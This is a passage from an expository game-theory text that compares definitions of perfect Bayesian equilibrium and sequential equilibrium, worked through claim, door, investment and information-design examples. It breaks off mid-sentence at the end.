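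One objection to assuming common beliefs, reported by Manea, is that different players have no reason to share a theory about something that was not supposed to happen. The usual reply is that equilibrium analysis already assumes that players agree about each other's strategies, so it would be odd for them to disagree only after a surprise. But players could have learned to agree about strategies from repeated experience, and they would learn little that way about moves that nobody makes.

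Independent updating is easier to justify, because player 2 has no information about player 1's type to reveal. The assumption would be poor if players 1 and 2 might both have acted on a rumour that player 3 had not heard, but in that case the modeller has left relevant private information out of the types.

### Version B when Weak claimants are common

The claim example is a signalling game, in which an informed player moves first and an uninformed player sees the move and responds. The optional conditions have no effect here, because only player 2 has anything to learn. Battigalli, Catonini and De Vito remark that everybody agrees on what perfect Bayesian equilibrium means for signalling games. The weak version gives the same equilibria, since player 2 moves only once and never has to update again after an unexpected move.

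Let $p$ be the prior probability that player 1 is Weak. Write $s$ and $k$ for the probabilities that the Strong and Weak types claim, $f$ for the probability that player 2 fights a claim, and $w$ for player 2's belief after a claim that player 1 is Weak. An equilibrium of version B has to meet three requirements:

- As before, a claim is worth $1 - 2f$ to the Strong type and $1 - 3f$ to the Weak type. Each type claims if this value is positive, does not claim if it is negative, and may do either if it is zero.
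- Player 2 fights if $w$ is above the threshold of two thirds, gives way if it is below, and may do either at exactly two thirds.
- Bayes' rule requires $w\,[(1 - p)s + pk] = pk$. If neither type claims, both sides are zero and $w$ can take any value.

When $p$ is one half, both types can claim in equilibrium because player 2 gives way. This is no longer possible when $p$ is 0.8. If both types always claimed, $w$ would also be 0.8, so player 2 would fight and neither type would want to claim.

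The types cannot separate completely either. If only the Strong type claimed, player 2 would give way to every claim, so the Weak type would claim too. If only the Weak type claimed, player 2 would fight, and the Weak type would get −2 instead of 0.

What remains possible is that the Weak type claims some of the time. This requires the Weak type to be indifferent, so $1 - 3f = 0$ and player 2 fights with probability one third. The Strong type then expects 1/3 from a claim and always claims. Player 2 will randomise only if $w$ is two thirds, which determines how often the Weak type claims:

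$$\frac{0.8k}{0.2 + 0.8k} = \frac23, \quad \text{so } k = \frac12.$$

With these probabilities, no one can gain by changing their move:

| Who decides | Move | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1, if Strong | Claim | ⅔ × 1 + ⅓ × (−1) = ⅓ |
| Player 1, if Strong | Do not claim | 0 |
| Player 1, if Weak | Claim | ⅔ × 1 + ⅓ × (−2) = 0 |
| Player 1, if Weak | Do not claim | 0 |
| Player 2, after a claim | Fight | ⅓ × (−1) + ⅔ × 2 = 1 |
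| Player 2, after a claim | Give way | 1 |

This equilibrium is partly revealing. A claim lowers the probability that player 1 is Weak from 0.8 to two thirds, while no claim shows that she is Weak. Claims occur with probability 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.6, so player 2's expected payoff before play is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 2 = 1.4. Player 1's expected payoff is 0.2 × ⅓ = 1/15, all of it from when she is Strong.

Each player's probabilities depend on the other's payoffs. Player 2 fights one claim in three because that makes the Weak type indifferent, and the Weak type claims often enough to make player 2 indifferent. For any $p$ above two thirds, the same calculation gives

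$$k = \frac{2(1 - p)}{p}.$$

If $p$ rises from 0.8 to 0.9, the Weak type's probability of claiming falls from 1/2 to 2/9. Player 2 still believes that a claimant is Weak with probability 2/3 and still fights a claim with probability 1/3, even though Weak players are more common. At the original prior of 1/2, the formula would give $k = 2$, which is impossible because $k$ is a probability, so the only equilibria are those found in the previous section.

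The equilibria without claims exist at both priors. When $p$ is 0.8, the only other equilibrium is the partly revealing one, which we can confirm by going through the possible values of $f$. If $f$ is below one third, both types claim and player 2 would want to fight for certain. If $f$ is between one third and one half, only the Strong type claims and player 2 would want to give way. If $f$ is one half, the Strong type is indifferent, but if she ever claimed, player 2 would know she was Strong and give way. This leaves $f = \tfrac13$, which is the partly revealing equilibrium, and values of at least one half with no claims.

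| Prior probability of Weak | Who claims | Player 2's belief in Weak after a claim | Probability that player 2 fights |
|---|---|---|---|
| ½ | Both types, always | ½ | 0 |
| ½ | Neither type | Above ⅔ | 1 |
| ½ | Neither type | Exactly ⅔ | ½ or more |
| 0.8 | Strong always, Weak half the time | ⅔ | ⅓ |
| 0.8 | Neither type | Above ⅔ | 1 |
| 0.8 | Neither type | Exactly ⅔ | ½ or more |

All of these satisfy Osborne and Rubinstein's four conditions. When neither type claims, an unexpected claim is player 1's own move, so it may change player 2's belief about player 1, but Bayes' rule does not determine how. Player 2 can justify fighting by keeping the prior belief if the prior is 0.8, but not if it is 0.5.

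## How is perfect Bayesian equilibrium defined when moves are hidden or types correlated?

Osborne and Rubinstein's definition covers only games in which players see every move and chance draws the types independently. Many games violate at least one of these conditions. A firm may not see its rival's private discounts, and bidders for an oil field usually have correlated estimates of how much oil there is. Papers about such games often define perfect Bayesian equilibrium as sequential rationality together with beliefs that follow Bayes' rule "whenever possible". González-Díaz and Meléndez-Jiménez (2010), in *On the Notion of Perfect Bayesian Equilibrium*, argue that this phrase is unclear even in some very simple games.

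### What "whenever possible" leaves open

We can tell their example as a story about a building with two doors. Player 1 locks the front door or leaves it open. Player 2 sees this choice and then locks the back door or leaves it open. If at least one door is open, an alarm sounds in player 3's office, but it does not show which door is open. In equilibrium, player 1 locks the front door, and player 2 would lock the back door whatever player 1 did.

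The alarm should therefore never sound. If it does, player 3's information set has three nodes: only the front door is open, only the back door is open, or both are. On one reading of "whenever possible", any belief is allowed, because Bayes' rule cannot condition on an alarm that had probability zero. But we could also compare just the two nodes where the front door is open. Player 2's strategy is to lock the back door in that case, so Bayes' rule gives "both open" a probability of zero. It still does not determine how likely "only the front" is compared with "only the back".

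González-Díaz and Meléndez-Jiménez find it more natural to rule out "both open", but they doubt that this reasoning can be turned into a general definition that is easy to use, and they propose a more modest one. An information set is regular if no later information set mixes nodes that come after it with nodes that do not. At a regular information set, we can form a game by cutting away the rest of the tree and letting chance select the starting node with the probabilities in the player's belief. A simple perfect Bayesian equilibrium is an assessment that gives a weak perfect Bayesian equilibrium in every such game.

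Every such equilibrium is subgame perfect, but the definition does not help player 3 interpret the alarm. Player 2's node after an open front door is not regular, because player 3's information set also contains a node where the front door is locked.

This gap can change how a game ends. In an example from *AGM-consistency and perfect Bayesian equilibrium. Part I* (Bonanno, 2010), player 1 chooses a, b or c, and c ends the game. After b, player 2 chooses d or e. Player 3 then chooses f or g, knowing only that player 1 did not choose c.

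| Path of play | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| c | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| a, then f | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| a, then g | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| b, d, then f | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| b, d, then g | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| b, e, then f | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| b, e, then g | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose player 1 chooses c, player 2 would choose d, and player 3 would choose f. Player 3 does better with g unless player 2 has chosen e, so f makes sense only if player 3 believes that player 2 has deviated from d to e. With that belief, the assessment is a simple perfect Bayesian equilibrium. If player 3 must instead believe that player 2 followed their strategy, f is never a best reply, because player 2 strictly prefers d whenever player 3 might choose f, and g is better once player 3 rules out e. Player 3 therefore chooses g, player 1 chooses a, and each player gets 2 instead of 1, 0 and 0 respectively.

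### Independent strategies

Battigalli (1996), in *Strategic Independence and Perfect Bayesian Equilibria*, starts from the principle that different players choose their strategies independently. An ordinary probability distribution cannot express this after a surprise. Battigalli therefore uses a conditional probability system, which specifies $P(A \mid B)$ for every non-empty event $B$, even if $B$ has probability zero. The events are sets of strategy profiles, and a chain rule links the probabilities:

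$$P(A \mid C) = P(A \mid B)\, P(B \mid C) \quad \text{whenever } A \subseteq B \subseteq C \text{ and } B \text{ is not empty.}$$

Now divide the players into two groups, $J$ and $K$. Let $A_J$ and $B_J$ be sets of strategies for the first group, and $C_K$ and $D_K$ non-empty sets of strategies for the second. The system has the independence property if

$$P(A_J \times C_K \mid B_J \times C_K) = P(A_J \times D_K \mid B_J \times D_K)$$

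for every such division and all such sets, with $B_J$ also non-empty. In other words, information that concerns only group $K$ never changes beliefs about group $J$, however surprising it is.

This settles the question about the doors. By the chain rule,

$$P(\text{both open} \mid \text{alarm}) = P(\text{both open} \mid \text{front open}) \times P(\text{front open} \mid \text{alarm}).$$

By independence, an open front door is no evidence about player 2's strategy, which is to lock the back door in that case. The first factor on the right is therefore zero, which makes the product zero. The same argument rules out player 3's belief in e in Bonanno's game.

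Battigalli leaves out chance moves for simplicity, but we can include chance as an extra player whose strategy is the prior. The types may be correlated with each other, as long as chance draws them independently of the players' strategies. In the previous section's example, player 2's two neighbours, players 1 and 3, decide at the same time whether to claim a field. Suppose both are Strong with probability 0.4, both are Weak with probability 0.4, and each of the two mixed combinations has probability 0.1. As before, player 1 always claims if Strong and claims half the time if Weak, while neither type of player 3 is supposed to claim.

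If both claim anyway, player 2 has to decide which type of player 3 would claim. Because the types are correlated, the answer is also evidence about player 1's type.

| Player 2's explanation of player 3's claim | Probability that player 1 is Weak, before counting player 1's claim | After counting it |
|---|---|---|
| Player 3 claims only if Weak | 0.8 | 2/3 |
| Player 3 claims only if Strong | 0.2 | 1/9 |
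| Player 3 claims in either case | 0.5 | 1/3 |

In the first row, for example, Bayes' rule gives (0.8 × ½)/(0.8 × ½ + 0.2 × 1) = 2/3. Player 2 may also give weight to several explanations, so the belief that player 1 is Weak can be anything from 1/9 to 2/3. With independent types it had to be 1/3.

*A Note on Stochastic Independence without Savage-Null Events* (Battigalli and Veronesi, 1996) derives the independence property from axioms about rational choice. Under the central axiom, when a decision's consequences depend on only one part of the uncertainty, news about the other part should be irrelevant to that decision, even if it is unexpected. Battigalli offers independence as a benchmark and does not claim that beliefs should always have this property. He finds that David Kreps and Garey Ramey make a "quite convincing case" for expecting correlated moves after a surprise.

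Fudenberg and Tirole had proposed a weaker condition for general games in 1991. If a player makes the same move at two nodes she cannot tell apart, her move must not change the relative probability of the two paths. They claimed that beliefs meeting their conditions would also satisfy Kreps and Wilson's consistency. Battigalli shows by example that this is false, and that the condition can allow different beliefs when the modeller draws two simultaneous moves in the opposite order.

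The main drawback of the independence property is that it takes a lot of work to check. In the doors example, player 1 has two strategies and player 2 has four, so even without player 3's strategies there are eight combinations and 255 non-empty events to condition on. Watson's *Perfect Bayesian Equilibrium* notes that applied papers have not adopted the property, and suggests that checking it is about as hard as checking Kreps and Wilson's condition.

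### Plausibility orders

Bonanno starts from the theory of belief revision, a branch of logic about how to revise beliefs when new information contradicts them. Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson founded the standard version, known as AGM after their initials. In AGM, a person who is surprised then considers only the most plausible possibilities that fit the new information.

To apply this to a game, Bonanno ranks all the nodes of the tree, including terminal nodes, from most to least plausible. Ties are allowed. The ranking has to meet three conditions:

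- No node is more plausible than the nodes before it.
- At every decision node, at least one move leads to an equally plausible node. If a move preserves plausibility at one node of an information set, it does so at all of them.
- Every chance move preserves plausibility.

The last condition means that in an expanded tree, all possible type profiles start out equally plausible, even if their probabilities differ. An assessment $(\sigma, \mu)$ is AGM-consistent if, for some such ranking, $\sigma$ gives positive probability to exactly the moves that preserve plausibility, and $\mu$ gives positive probability to exactly the most plausible nodes in each information set.

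One ranking for the two doors is as follows.

| Level | Nodes |
|---|---|
| Most plausible | Start; front locked; both locked |
| Next | Front open; only the front open; only the back open |
| Least plausible | Both open |

The table leaves out the nodes after player 3's move. Player 2's strategy is to lock the back door if the front is open, so leaving the back door open must lower the plausibility. "Both open" is therefore always less plausible than "only the front open". Since the two are in the same information set, player 3 must give "both open" a probability of zero.

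The ranking determines which nodes can have positive probability, but not how much. Bonanno therefore adds a version of Bayes' rule. For each level $E$ that contains a decision node with positive belief, there must be a probability distribution $\nu_E$ on the decision nodes of that level with positive belief. If one such node $v'$ follows another, $v$, by moves $a_1, \dots, a_m$, then

$$\nu_E(v') = \nu_E(v)\, \sigma(a_1) \cdots \sigma(a_m),$$

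and if the most plausible nodes of an information set $I$ are on level $E$, the belief at each node $v$ of $I$ is $\mu(v) = \nu_E(v)/\nu_E(I)$. A perfect Bayesian equilibrium in Bonanno's sense meets all these conditions and is sequentially rational. Every finite game has one, and it is always subgame perfect. At least one algorithm for computing equilibria uses the definition.

The ranking may allow the relative likelihood of earlier moves to change after a surprise, which some will find too permissive. *AGM-consistency and perfect Bayesian equilibrium. Part II* (Bonanno, 2014) gives a game in which player 1 is supposed to end the game with c but could choose a or b. Player 2 then moves without knowing whether it was a or b, and is supposed to end the game with d but could choose e, which passes the move to player 3. In one equilibrium, player 2 is certain of a, but if player 2 chooses e,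 player 3 becomes certain of b, as if player 2 could signal something that player 2 does not know. In another equilibrium, the probability of a similarly falls from three times that of b to one third of it.

*Exploring the Gap between Perfect Bayesian Equilibrium and Sequential Equilibrium* (Bonanno, 2016) adds conditions that exclude these reversals. One requires that, for nodes $v$ and $v'$ in the same information set, $v$ is at least as plausible as $v'$ exactly when $v$ followed by a move $a$ is at least as plausible as $v'$ followed by $a$. A parallel condition on probabilities keeps the relative likelihood of the two nodes unchanged after the move. Even with these and a further independence condition, the definition remains weaker than sequential equilibrium.

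### Deviations that go together

Some researchers want to allow correlation. *Conditional Probability Perfect Bayesian Equilibrium* (Merotto and Wolitzky, 2026) gives an example in which three firms decide whether to invest. A firm that invests gets the number of firms that invest minus 3/2, and a firm that stays out gets 0. Firms A and B move first, at the same time, and firm C sees only what B did. In equilibrium, all three invest.

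Suppose C sees that B has not invested. If C still believes that A invested, C expects 2 − 3/2 = 1/2 from investing and does so. But C might suspect that a problem in the market where A and B both operate kept A out too, in which case investing yields 1 − 3/2 = −1/2. C should invest only if the probability that A invested is at least one half. The independence property requires C to remain certain that A invested, whereas Merotto and Wolitzky want a definition that allows C to doubt it.

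They require only sequential rationality and beliefs that come from a single conditional probability system on the terminal nodes, shared by all players. From any node with positive belief, players must expect the equilibrium strategies to continue. Immediately after a surprise, the players may form any common belief.

Even for the claim example, such a system contains 4,032 conditional probabilities, because six leaves give 64 events and 63 non-empty events to condition on. Merotto and Wolitzky prove that it is enough to give each node $x$ a whole-number rank $r_x$ and a positive probability $p_x$. The belief at an information set then puts weight only on the nodes with the lowest rank there, in proportion to $p_x$.

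Ranks never fall along a path. After a node with positive belief, moves that the strategies prescribe leave the rank unchanged and multiply $p_x$ by their probability, while all other moves raise the rank. In version B of the claim example, suppose neither type claims, and player 2 would fight a claim and would believe that a claimant is Weak with probability three quarters. Eleven pairs of numbers are enough to show that these beliefs are consistent.

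| Nodes | Rank | Probability, Strong | Probability, Weak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root | 0 | 1 (before the draw) | 1 (before the draw) |
| Player 1's decision; leaf N | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Player 2's decision after a claim; leaf CF | 1 | 1/4 | 3/4 |
| Leaf CG | 2 | 1/4 | 3/4 |

The single system also matters when two information sets could follow the same surprise but neither follows the other. Suppose player 4 knows that player 1 or player 2 has deviated, but not which, and then sees player 3, who knows which, toss a fair coin. The coin is no evidence about who deviated, so player 4 should hold the same belief after heads as after tails. Merotto and Wolitzky's definition requires this. George Mailath's "almost perfect Bayesian equilibrium", a slightly weaker textbook concept, would allow player 4 to believe that player 1 deviated after heads but that player 2 did after tails.

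### An uninformed sender who reveals the state

The most practical reason to restrict beliefs comes from information design, the study of how one party chooses what another will learn. For example, a drug company designs a trial, and a regulator sees both the design and the result. Watson gives a minimal example. The state is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and neither player sees it. Player 1, the sender, chooses an experiment, which produces outcome 0 or 1 with probabilities that depend on the state. Player 2 sees the experiment and its outcome, then decides whether to act. Player 2 gets 1 from acting in state 1, −2 from acting in state 0, and 0 from not acting. The sender wants player 2 to act whatever the state.

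If player 2 believes that the state is 1 with probability $w$, acting yields $w - 2(1 - w) = 3w - 2$, so player 2 is willing to act when $w$ is at least two thirds. Consider experiments that always give outcome 1 in state 1 and give it with probability $x$ in state 0. After outcome 1, Bayes' rule gives

$$w = \frac{\tfrac12}{\tfrac12 + \tfrac12 x} = \frac{1}{1 + x}.$$

This is at least two thirds as long as $x$ is at most one half.

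| Experiment | $x$ | Player 2's belief in state 1 after outcome 1 | Probability that player 2 acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully informative | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Best for the sender | 1/2 | 2/3 | 3/4 |

No other experiment does better for the sender. Player 2 acts only when state 1 has a probability of at least two thirds, so state 1 must hold in at least two thirds of the cases where player 2 acts. State 1 occurs half the time, so player 2 can act at most three quarters of the time.

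The game also has a weak perfect Bayesian equilibrium in which the sender chooses the fully informative experiment. Most papers on information design do not consider it and conclude that the sender chooses the best experiment. In this equilibrium, if the sender chooses any other experiment, player 2 becomes certain that the state is 0 and does not act, unless the outcome proves that the state is 1. Player 2 thus treats the deviation as evidence about a state that the sender has never seen. Outcomes that prove state 1 occur at most half the time, so the sender cannot gain by deviating. The same threat supports an equilibrium for any $x$ between 0 and 1/2, so player 2 may act with any probability from 1/2 to 3/4.

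Osborne and Rubinstein's definition does not apply, because the outcome of the experiment depends on a state that nobody observes. One could remove the strange equilibrium by redrawing the tree so that chance draws the outcome first and the state only after player 2 has moved. The description of the game then fixes player 2's belief about the state, because it is a belief about a future chance move. Watson objects that this does not work in general. If two such games run side by side and each sender sees the state that matters in the other game, chance would have to draw each state early for one player and late for another. A definition is also unsatisfactory if it yields different equilibria for equivalent trees.

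### Plain consistency

Watson's alternative is plain consistency, which applies Bayes' rule to parts of the strategy profile separately. Divide each profile $s$, including chance's moves, into two parts, $s_L$ and $s_M$. Let $p$ be a player's belief about $s$ at one information set and $p'$ the belief at the same player's next one. Suppose that $p$ treats the two parts as independent, and that the player then learns that $s_L$ is in some set $E_L$ and $s_M$ is in some set $E_M$. If $p_L(E_L) > 0$, then the new belief about the first part must be

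$$p'_L(X_L) = \frac{p_L(X_L \cap E_L)}{p_L(E_L)} \quad \text{for every set } X_L,$$

and $p'$ must still treat the parts as independent. This holds even if the player thought $E_M$ was impossible.

In the information-design example, let the first part be chance's draws and the second the sender's choice. We can treat chance as drawing the state and, in advance, the outcome of every possible experiment. If player 2 unexpectedly sees the sender's best experiment with outcome 1, player 2 learns that the sender chose this experiment, an event with probability zero, and that chance's draws give it outcome 1, an event with probability three quarters. Plain consistency requires Bayes' rule for chance's draws, so the probability of state 1 is (1/2)/(3/4) = 2/3, and player 2 can no longer become certain of state 0.

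This also determines the outcome of the game. If $x$ is slightly below one half, player 2's belief after outcome 1 is slightly above two thirds, so player 2 strictly prefers to act. The sender can therefore bring the probability of action as close to three quarters as she likes. In equilibrium this probability must be exactly three quarters, so she chooses the best experiment and player 2 acts when indifferent.

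Plain consistency also gives the range from 1/9 to 2/3 for the neighbours with correlated types, and it rules out "both open" in the door story. Whether the alarm sounds does not depend on what player 2 planned to do if the front door was open, so player 3 has no reason to revise their belief about that plan.

If player 2 could not see the front door, the alarm would mean "the front door is open or the back door is open", and the formula above would not apply. Watson's general version handles this by supposing that the front door is open. The alarm then provides no information about the back door, so player 3 must still believe that player 2 locked it. Bonanno criticised an earlier draft of Watson's paper for allowing player 3 to think that both players had deviated in such a case. The 2025 version excludes this belief if the analyst applies the condition in full.

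The analyst can also apply plain consistency only to selected parts of the game, and Watson takes no position on how widely to use it. This flexibility makes it practical, but two papers that use plain consistency may impose conditions of different strength. A moderate version, limited to information of the "this and that" kind, already implies subgame perfection. Before play reaches a subgame, players have learned nothing about how the others will behave in it, so they must still expect the others to follow their equilibrium strategies there.

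Watson also looked at ten articles with senders or designers published in the five leading general economics journals in 2022 and 2023. One used perfect Bayesian equilibrium without formally defining it, and seven did not analyse the full game. The results of such papers may well be correct, but they rely on an unstated restriction on beliefs. The choice can matter for published results. According to Watson, a main result in a 2021 paper by Daniel Krähmer depends on an equilibrium much like the one with the fully informative experiment.

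### How the definitions compare

| Definition | Implies subgame perfection? | Covers infinite games? | How hard is it to check? | Can an uninformed player's surprise move "reveal" the state? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak perfect Bayesian equilibrium | No | Yes | Easy: Bayes' rule on the path only | Yes |
| Simple perfect Bayesian equilibrium (González-Díaz and Meléndez-Jiménez) | Yes | Its authors say it extends naturally | Easy: weak equilibrium from each regular information set | Yes |
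| Plausibility order (Bonanno, basic version) | Yes | No | Moderate: find a ranking and fit probabilities to it | Yes |
| Shared conditional probability system (Merotto and Wolitzky) | Yes | The definition extends, but existence is a delicate question | Moderate: one rank and one probability per node | Yes |
| Plain consistency (Watson) | Yes | Yes | Moderate: depends on how widely one applies it | No |
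| Independence property (Battigalli) | Yes | No | Hard: probabilities for every event | No |

We cannot rank all of these by strictness. The independence property implies plain consistency, and equilibria that satisfy it also satisfy Merotto and Wolitzky's definition. But Merotto and Wolitzky show that neither their definition nor Watson's implies the other. Plain consistency forbids some correlated explanations of surprises that their definition allows, but it does not require a player's beliefs to be compatible at two information sets that could follow the same surprise, as in the coin example.

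The definitions also differ on whether players may disagree about another player's type. In the three-player guessing game of the previous section, players 2 and 3 failed to cooperate because each was certain of a different type for player 1. Only the independence property rules out such disagreement. Watson's condition applies to one player at a time, so it doesn't restrict how player 2's beliefs relate to player 3's. Bonanno's and Merotto and Wolitzky's definitions give all players a single ranking or system, but they still allow the disagreement. Player 2 was not supposed to continue, so if player 2 does, player 3 may reinterpret player 1's move.

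No definition has become standard, and Battigalli's *Perfect Bayesian Equilibrium* calls the situation a "mess". The choice of definition makes no difference in signalling games such as the claim example, so all six definitions allow the equilibrium of version B in which neither type claims.

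## What does sequential equilibrium add?

The definitions in the previous section state directly what players may believe off the path. Kreps and Wilson instead derive beliefs from unlikely mistakes. If every player has some chance of making every available move, play can reach every information set, and Bayes' rule determines every belief. We then let the chance of a mistake shrink to zero and take the limit of these beliefs. Sequential equilibrium is stricter than perfect Bayesian equilibrium. *Equilibrium Refinements* (Wolitzky, 2024) places all the various definitions of perfect Bayesian equilibrium between the weak version and sequential equilibrium.

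### Beliefs from vanishing trembles

A strategy profile is fully mixed if every type plays every available move with positive probability at each of its information sets. Under a fully mixed profile $\sigma^m$, Bayes' rule determines the whole belief system $\mu^m$.

An assessment $(\sigma, \mu)$ is consistent if some sequence of fully mixed profiles $\sigma^1, \sigma^2, \dots$ converges to $\sigma$ while the beliefs $\mu^1, \mu^2, \dots$ derived from them by Bayes' rule converge to $\mu$. A sequential equilibrium is an assessment that is consistent and sequentially rational. The profiles in the sequence need not be optimal for any player, since they serve only to generate beliefs.

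Only the players tremble. The prior $q$ is the same at every step of the sequence, so an impossible type profile stays impossible. A player who cannot tell two states apart must also tremble equally often in both. In the information-design example, the sender has not seen the state, so she must tremble to each experiment equally often in both states. This removes the strange equilibrium in which player 2 treated an unexpected experiment as evidence that the state was 0. Watson's *Perfect Bayesian Equilibrium* notes that in any sequential equilibrium, a sender with finitely many experiments to choose from picks one close to the best.

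In version B of the claim example, suppose neither type is supposed to claim. If the Strong type claims by mistake with probability $\varepsilon$ and the Weak type with probability $2\varepsilon$, player 2's belief in Weak after a claim is

$$w = \frac{\tfrac12 \times 2\varepsilon}{\tfrac12 \times 2\varepsilon + \tfrac12 \times \varepsilon} = \frac23.$$

The $\varepsilon$ cancels, so the belief is still two thirds in the limit. Other rates lead to other beliefs.

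| Strong claims by mistake | Weak claims by mistake | Limit of player 2's belief in Weak | Player 2's best move after a claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\varepsilon$ | $\varepsilon^2$ | 0 | Give way |
| $\varepsilon$ | $\varepsilon$ | 1/2 | Give way |
| $\varepsilon$ | $2\varepsilon$ | 2/3 | Either |
| $\varepsilon$ | $3\varepsilon$ | 3/4 | Fight |
| $\varepsilon^2$ | $\varepsilon$ | 1 | Fight |

Any belief from 0 to 1 is therefore consistent, and the equilibrium in which neither type claims is sequential. With a prior of one half, this equilibrium requires the Weak type to make mistakes at least twice as often as the Strong type. The next section discusses whether such beliefs are reasonable.

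Applied papers choose tremble rates in the same way. In *The Price of Anarchy in Markets for Lemons* (2026), sellers with high or low news about their goods quote prices to a buyer. Mistakes after high news become negligible compared with mistakes after low news, so a buyer who sees a price that no seller was supposed to quote becomes almost certain that the seller's news is low.

Consistency has more effect when different numbers of mistakes can lead to the same information set. In the previous section's door story, the alarm can mean that player 1 alone made a mistake ("only the front open") or that players 1 and 2 each made one ("both open"). As mistakes become rare, the likelihood of the second explanation relative to the first goes to zero, so player 3 must rule it out. Consistency also makes players 2 and 3 agree in the three-player guessing game, because their beliefs come from the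 same sequence and player 2 cannot tremble differently for types it cannot tell apart.

### Why a sequential equilibrium always exists

Every finite game with perfect recall has at least one sequential equilibrium. *A Characterization of Sequential Equilibrium through ε-Perfect γ-Sequential Equilibrium* (2025) remarks that Kreps and Wilson could prove this only indirectly, because their definition gives no method for constructing one. They relied on the existence of a trembling-hand perfect equilibrium, which Selten had defined in 1975. The proof, as Manea and Wolitzky present it, goes roughly as follows:

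1. Give every information set in the expanded tree its own agent, who has the payoffs of the player moving there. In the claim example, the agents are Strong player 1, Weak player 1 and player 2.
2. Require every agent to play each move with at least some small probability, below $\varepsilon$. The restricted game has a Nash equilibrium by the standard existence theorem.
3. Let $\varepsilon$ go to zero. All strategies and beliefs consist of numbers between 0 and 1, so we can select a sequence of these equilibria along which both converge. Call the limit $(\sigma, \mu)$.
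4. The limit is consistent because every profile in the sequence is fully mixed.
5. It is also sequentially rational. If $\sigma$ gives a move positive probability, that move eventually has more than the required minimum, so it must be a best reply in the restricted games. Expected payoffs change continuously with strategies and beliefs, so it is still a best reply in the limit.

The last step shows only that no player gains by changing a single move. This is enough because consistent beliefs at different information sets are related in the way the one-deviation principle requires.

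Suppose the prior in version B is one half and every move has the same minimum probability. If both types claimed only with this minimum probability, player 2 would assign probability one half to the Weak type after a claim and give way, so both types would want to claim. The restricted game therefore leads to the equilibrium in which both types claim. If the Weak type's minimum for claiming is three times the Strong type's, the restricted game also has an equilibrium in which claims occur only by mistake and player 2 fights. Selten's definition allows the minimums to differ, so the equilibrium without claims is also trembling-hand perfect.

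An example in Peck's *Perfect Bayesian Equilibrium* shows why each information set needs its own agent. Player 1 first chooses A or B, and A ends the game. After B, player 2 chooses L or R, and L ends the game. After R, player 1 chooses a or b.

| Path of play | Player 1's payoff | Player 2's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 |
| B, L | 0 | 2 |
| B, R, a | 2 | 0 |
| B, R, b | 3 | 3 |

At the last move, player 1 prefers b. But if she trembles between complete plans, player 2 may think that her most likely mistake is "B, then a". Player 2 would then choose L, so player 1 chooses A. If a separate agent makes each of player 1's moves, the later agent almost certainly chooses b, even when the earlier agent chose B by mistake. Player 2 therefore chooses R, and player 1's best choice is B.

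Every trembling-hand perfect equilibrium is sequential for suitable beliefs, as the existence proof shows, but some sequential equilibria are not perfect. Perfection requires each strategy to be a best reply to the trembles, whereas sequential equilibrium uses the trembles only to form beliefs. In a game from Manea, two players move at the same time, and each gets 1 if player 1 chooses U and player 2 chooses L, and 0 otherwise. The pair D and R is a sequential equilibrium because neither player can gain by changing alone. It is not perfect because any chance that player 2 chooses L makes U better than D.

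The difference comes from ties in payoffs. For almost all terminal payoffs, the two concepts give the same outcomes. Sequential equilibrium is also less sensitive to small changes in payoffs. If D and R gave each player $1/n$ instead of 0, the pair would be perfect for every $n$ but not in the limit, where the payoffs are 0. By contrast, a limit of sequential equilibria is always a sequential equilibrium of the limiting game.

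### How it compares with perfect Bayesian equilibrium under observed actions

When players see every move and chance draws the types independently, every sequential equilibrium satisfies Osborne and Rubinstein's four conditions for perfect Bayesian equilibrium. To see why, take a fully mixed profile $\sigma^m$ from the sequence behind a consistent assessment. Let $\pi_i^m(h \mid t_i)$ be the probability that type $t_i$ makes all of player $i$'s moves in the history $h$, that is, the product of their probabilities. Since types are independent and players tremble independently, the probability of drawing $t$ and reaching $h$ is a product with one factor for each player, $p_i(t_i)\, \pi_i^m(h \mid t_i)$. The belief about player $i$ is therefore

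$$\mu_i^m(t_i \mid h) = \frac{p_i(t_i)\, \pi_i^m(h \mid t_i)}{\sum_{t'_i} p_i(t'_i)\, \pi_i^m(h \mid t'_i)},$$

and the belief about several players is the product of the beliefs about each.

This formula equals the prior at the start of the game. It does not depend on who holds the belief, and the only moves in it are player $i$'s own, so beliefs are action-determined. Bayes' rule also holds after every move, which we can write without a fraction as

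$$\mu_i^m(t_i \mid h, a) \sum_{t'_i} \sigma_i^m(a_i \mid t'_i, h)\, \mu_i^m(t'_i \mid h) = \sigma_i^m(a_i \mid t_i, h)\, \mu_i^m(t_i \mid h).$$

These properties are all equations, so they still hold in the limit along a suitable subsequence. Where the sum is positive in the limit, dividing by it gives the usual form of Bayes' rule. Both definitions include the remaining condition, sequential rationality.

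The converse holds only in some games. Fudenberg and Tirole show that their perfect Bayesian equilibrium coincides with sequential equilibrium in games with two stages, such as signalling games, and in games where each player has at most two types. In a two-stage game, players learn from moves only once, before anyone has ruled out a type, so suitable trembles can produce any belief after an unexpected move. If a player has two types, the others can rule out at most one, but with three types they can rule out two, and the two definitions treat the relative likelihood of those types differently.

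Suppose player 1 is Strong, Medium or Weak with equal probability. She first decides whether to claim a field. If she claims it, she sends soldiers, ploughs or grazes cattle, and player 2 then decides whether to fight. Player 1 gets 0 if she makes no claim. Sending soldiers gives the Strong type 1 and the other types −2, while ploughing or grazing gives every type −1. Player 2's choice does not affect these payoffs. Only the Strong type claims, and she sends soldiers. If a Medium or Weak player 1 claimed by mistake, she would be indifferent between ploughing and grazing, so let both types choose each with probability one half.

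After a claim, player 2 is certain that player 1 is Strong. If player 1 then ploughs or grazes, Bayes' rule does not apply, because the Strong type would do neither. Perfect Bayesian equilibrium therefore lets player 2 become certain after ploughing that player 1 is Weak, but certain after grazing that player 1 is Medium. A player 2 who wants to fight Weak claimants but not Medium ones can then plan to fight after ploughing and give way after grazing.

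Consistency does not allow these beliefs. Along any sequence of trembles,

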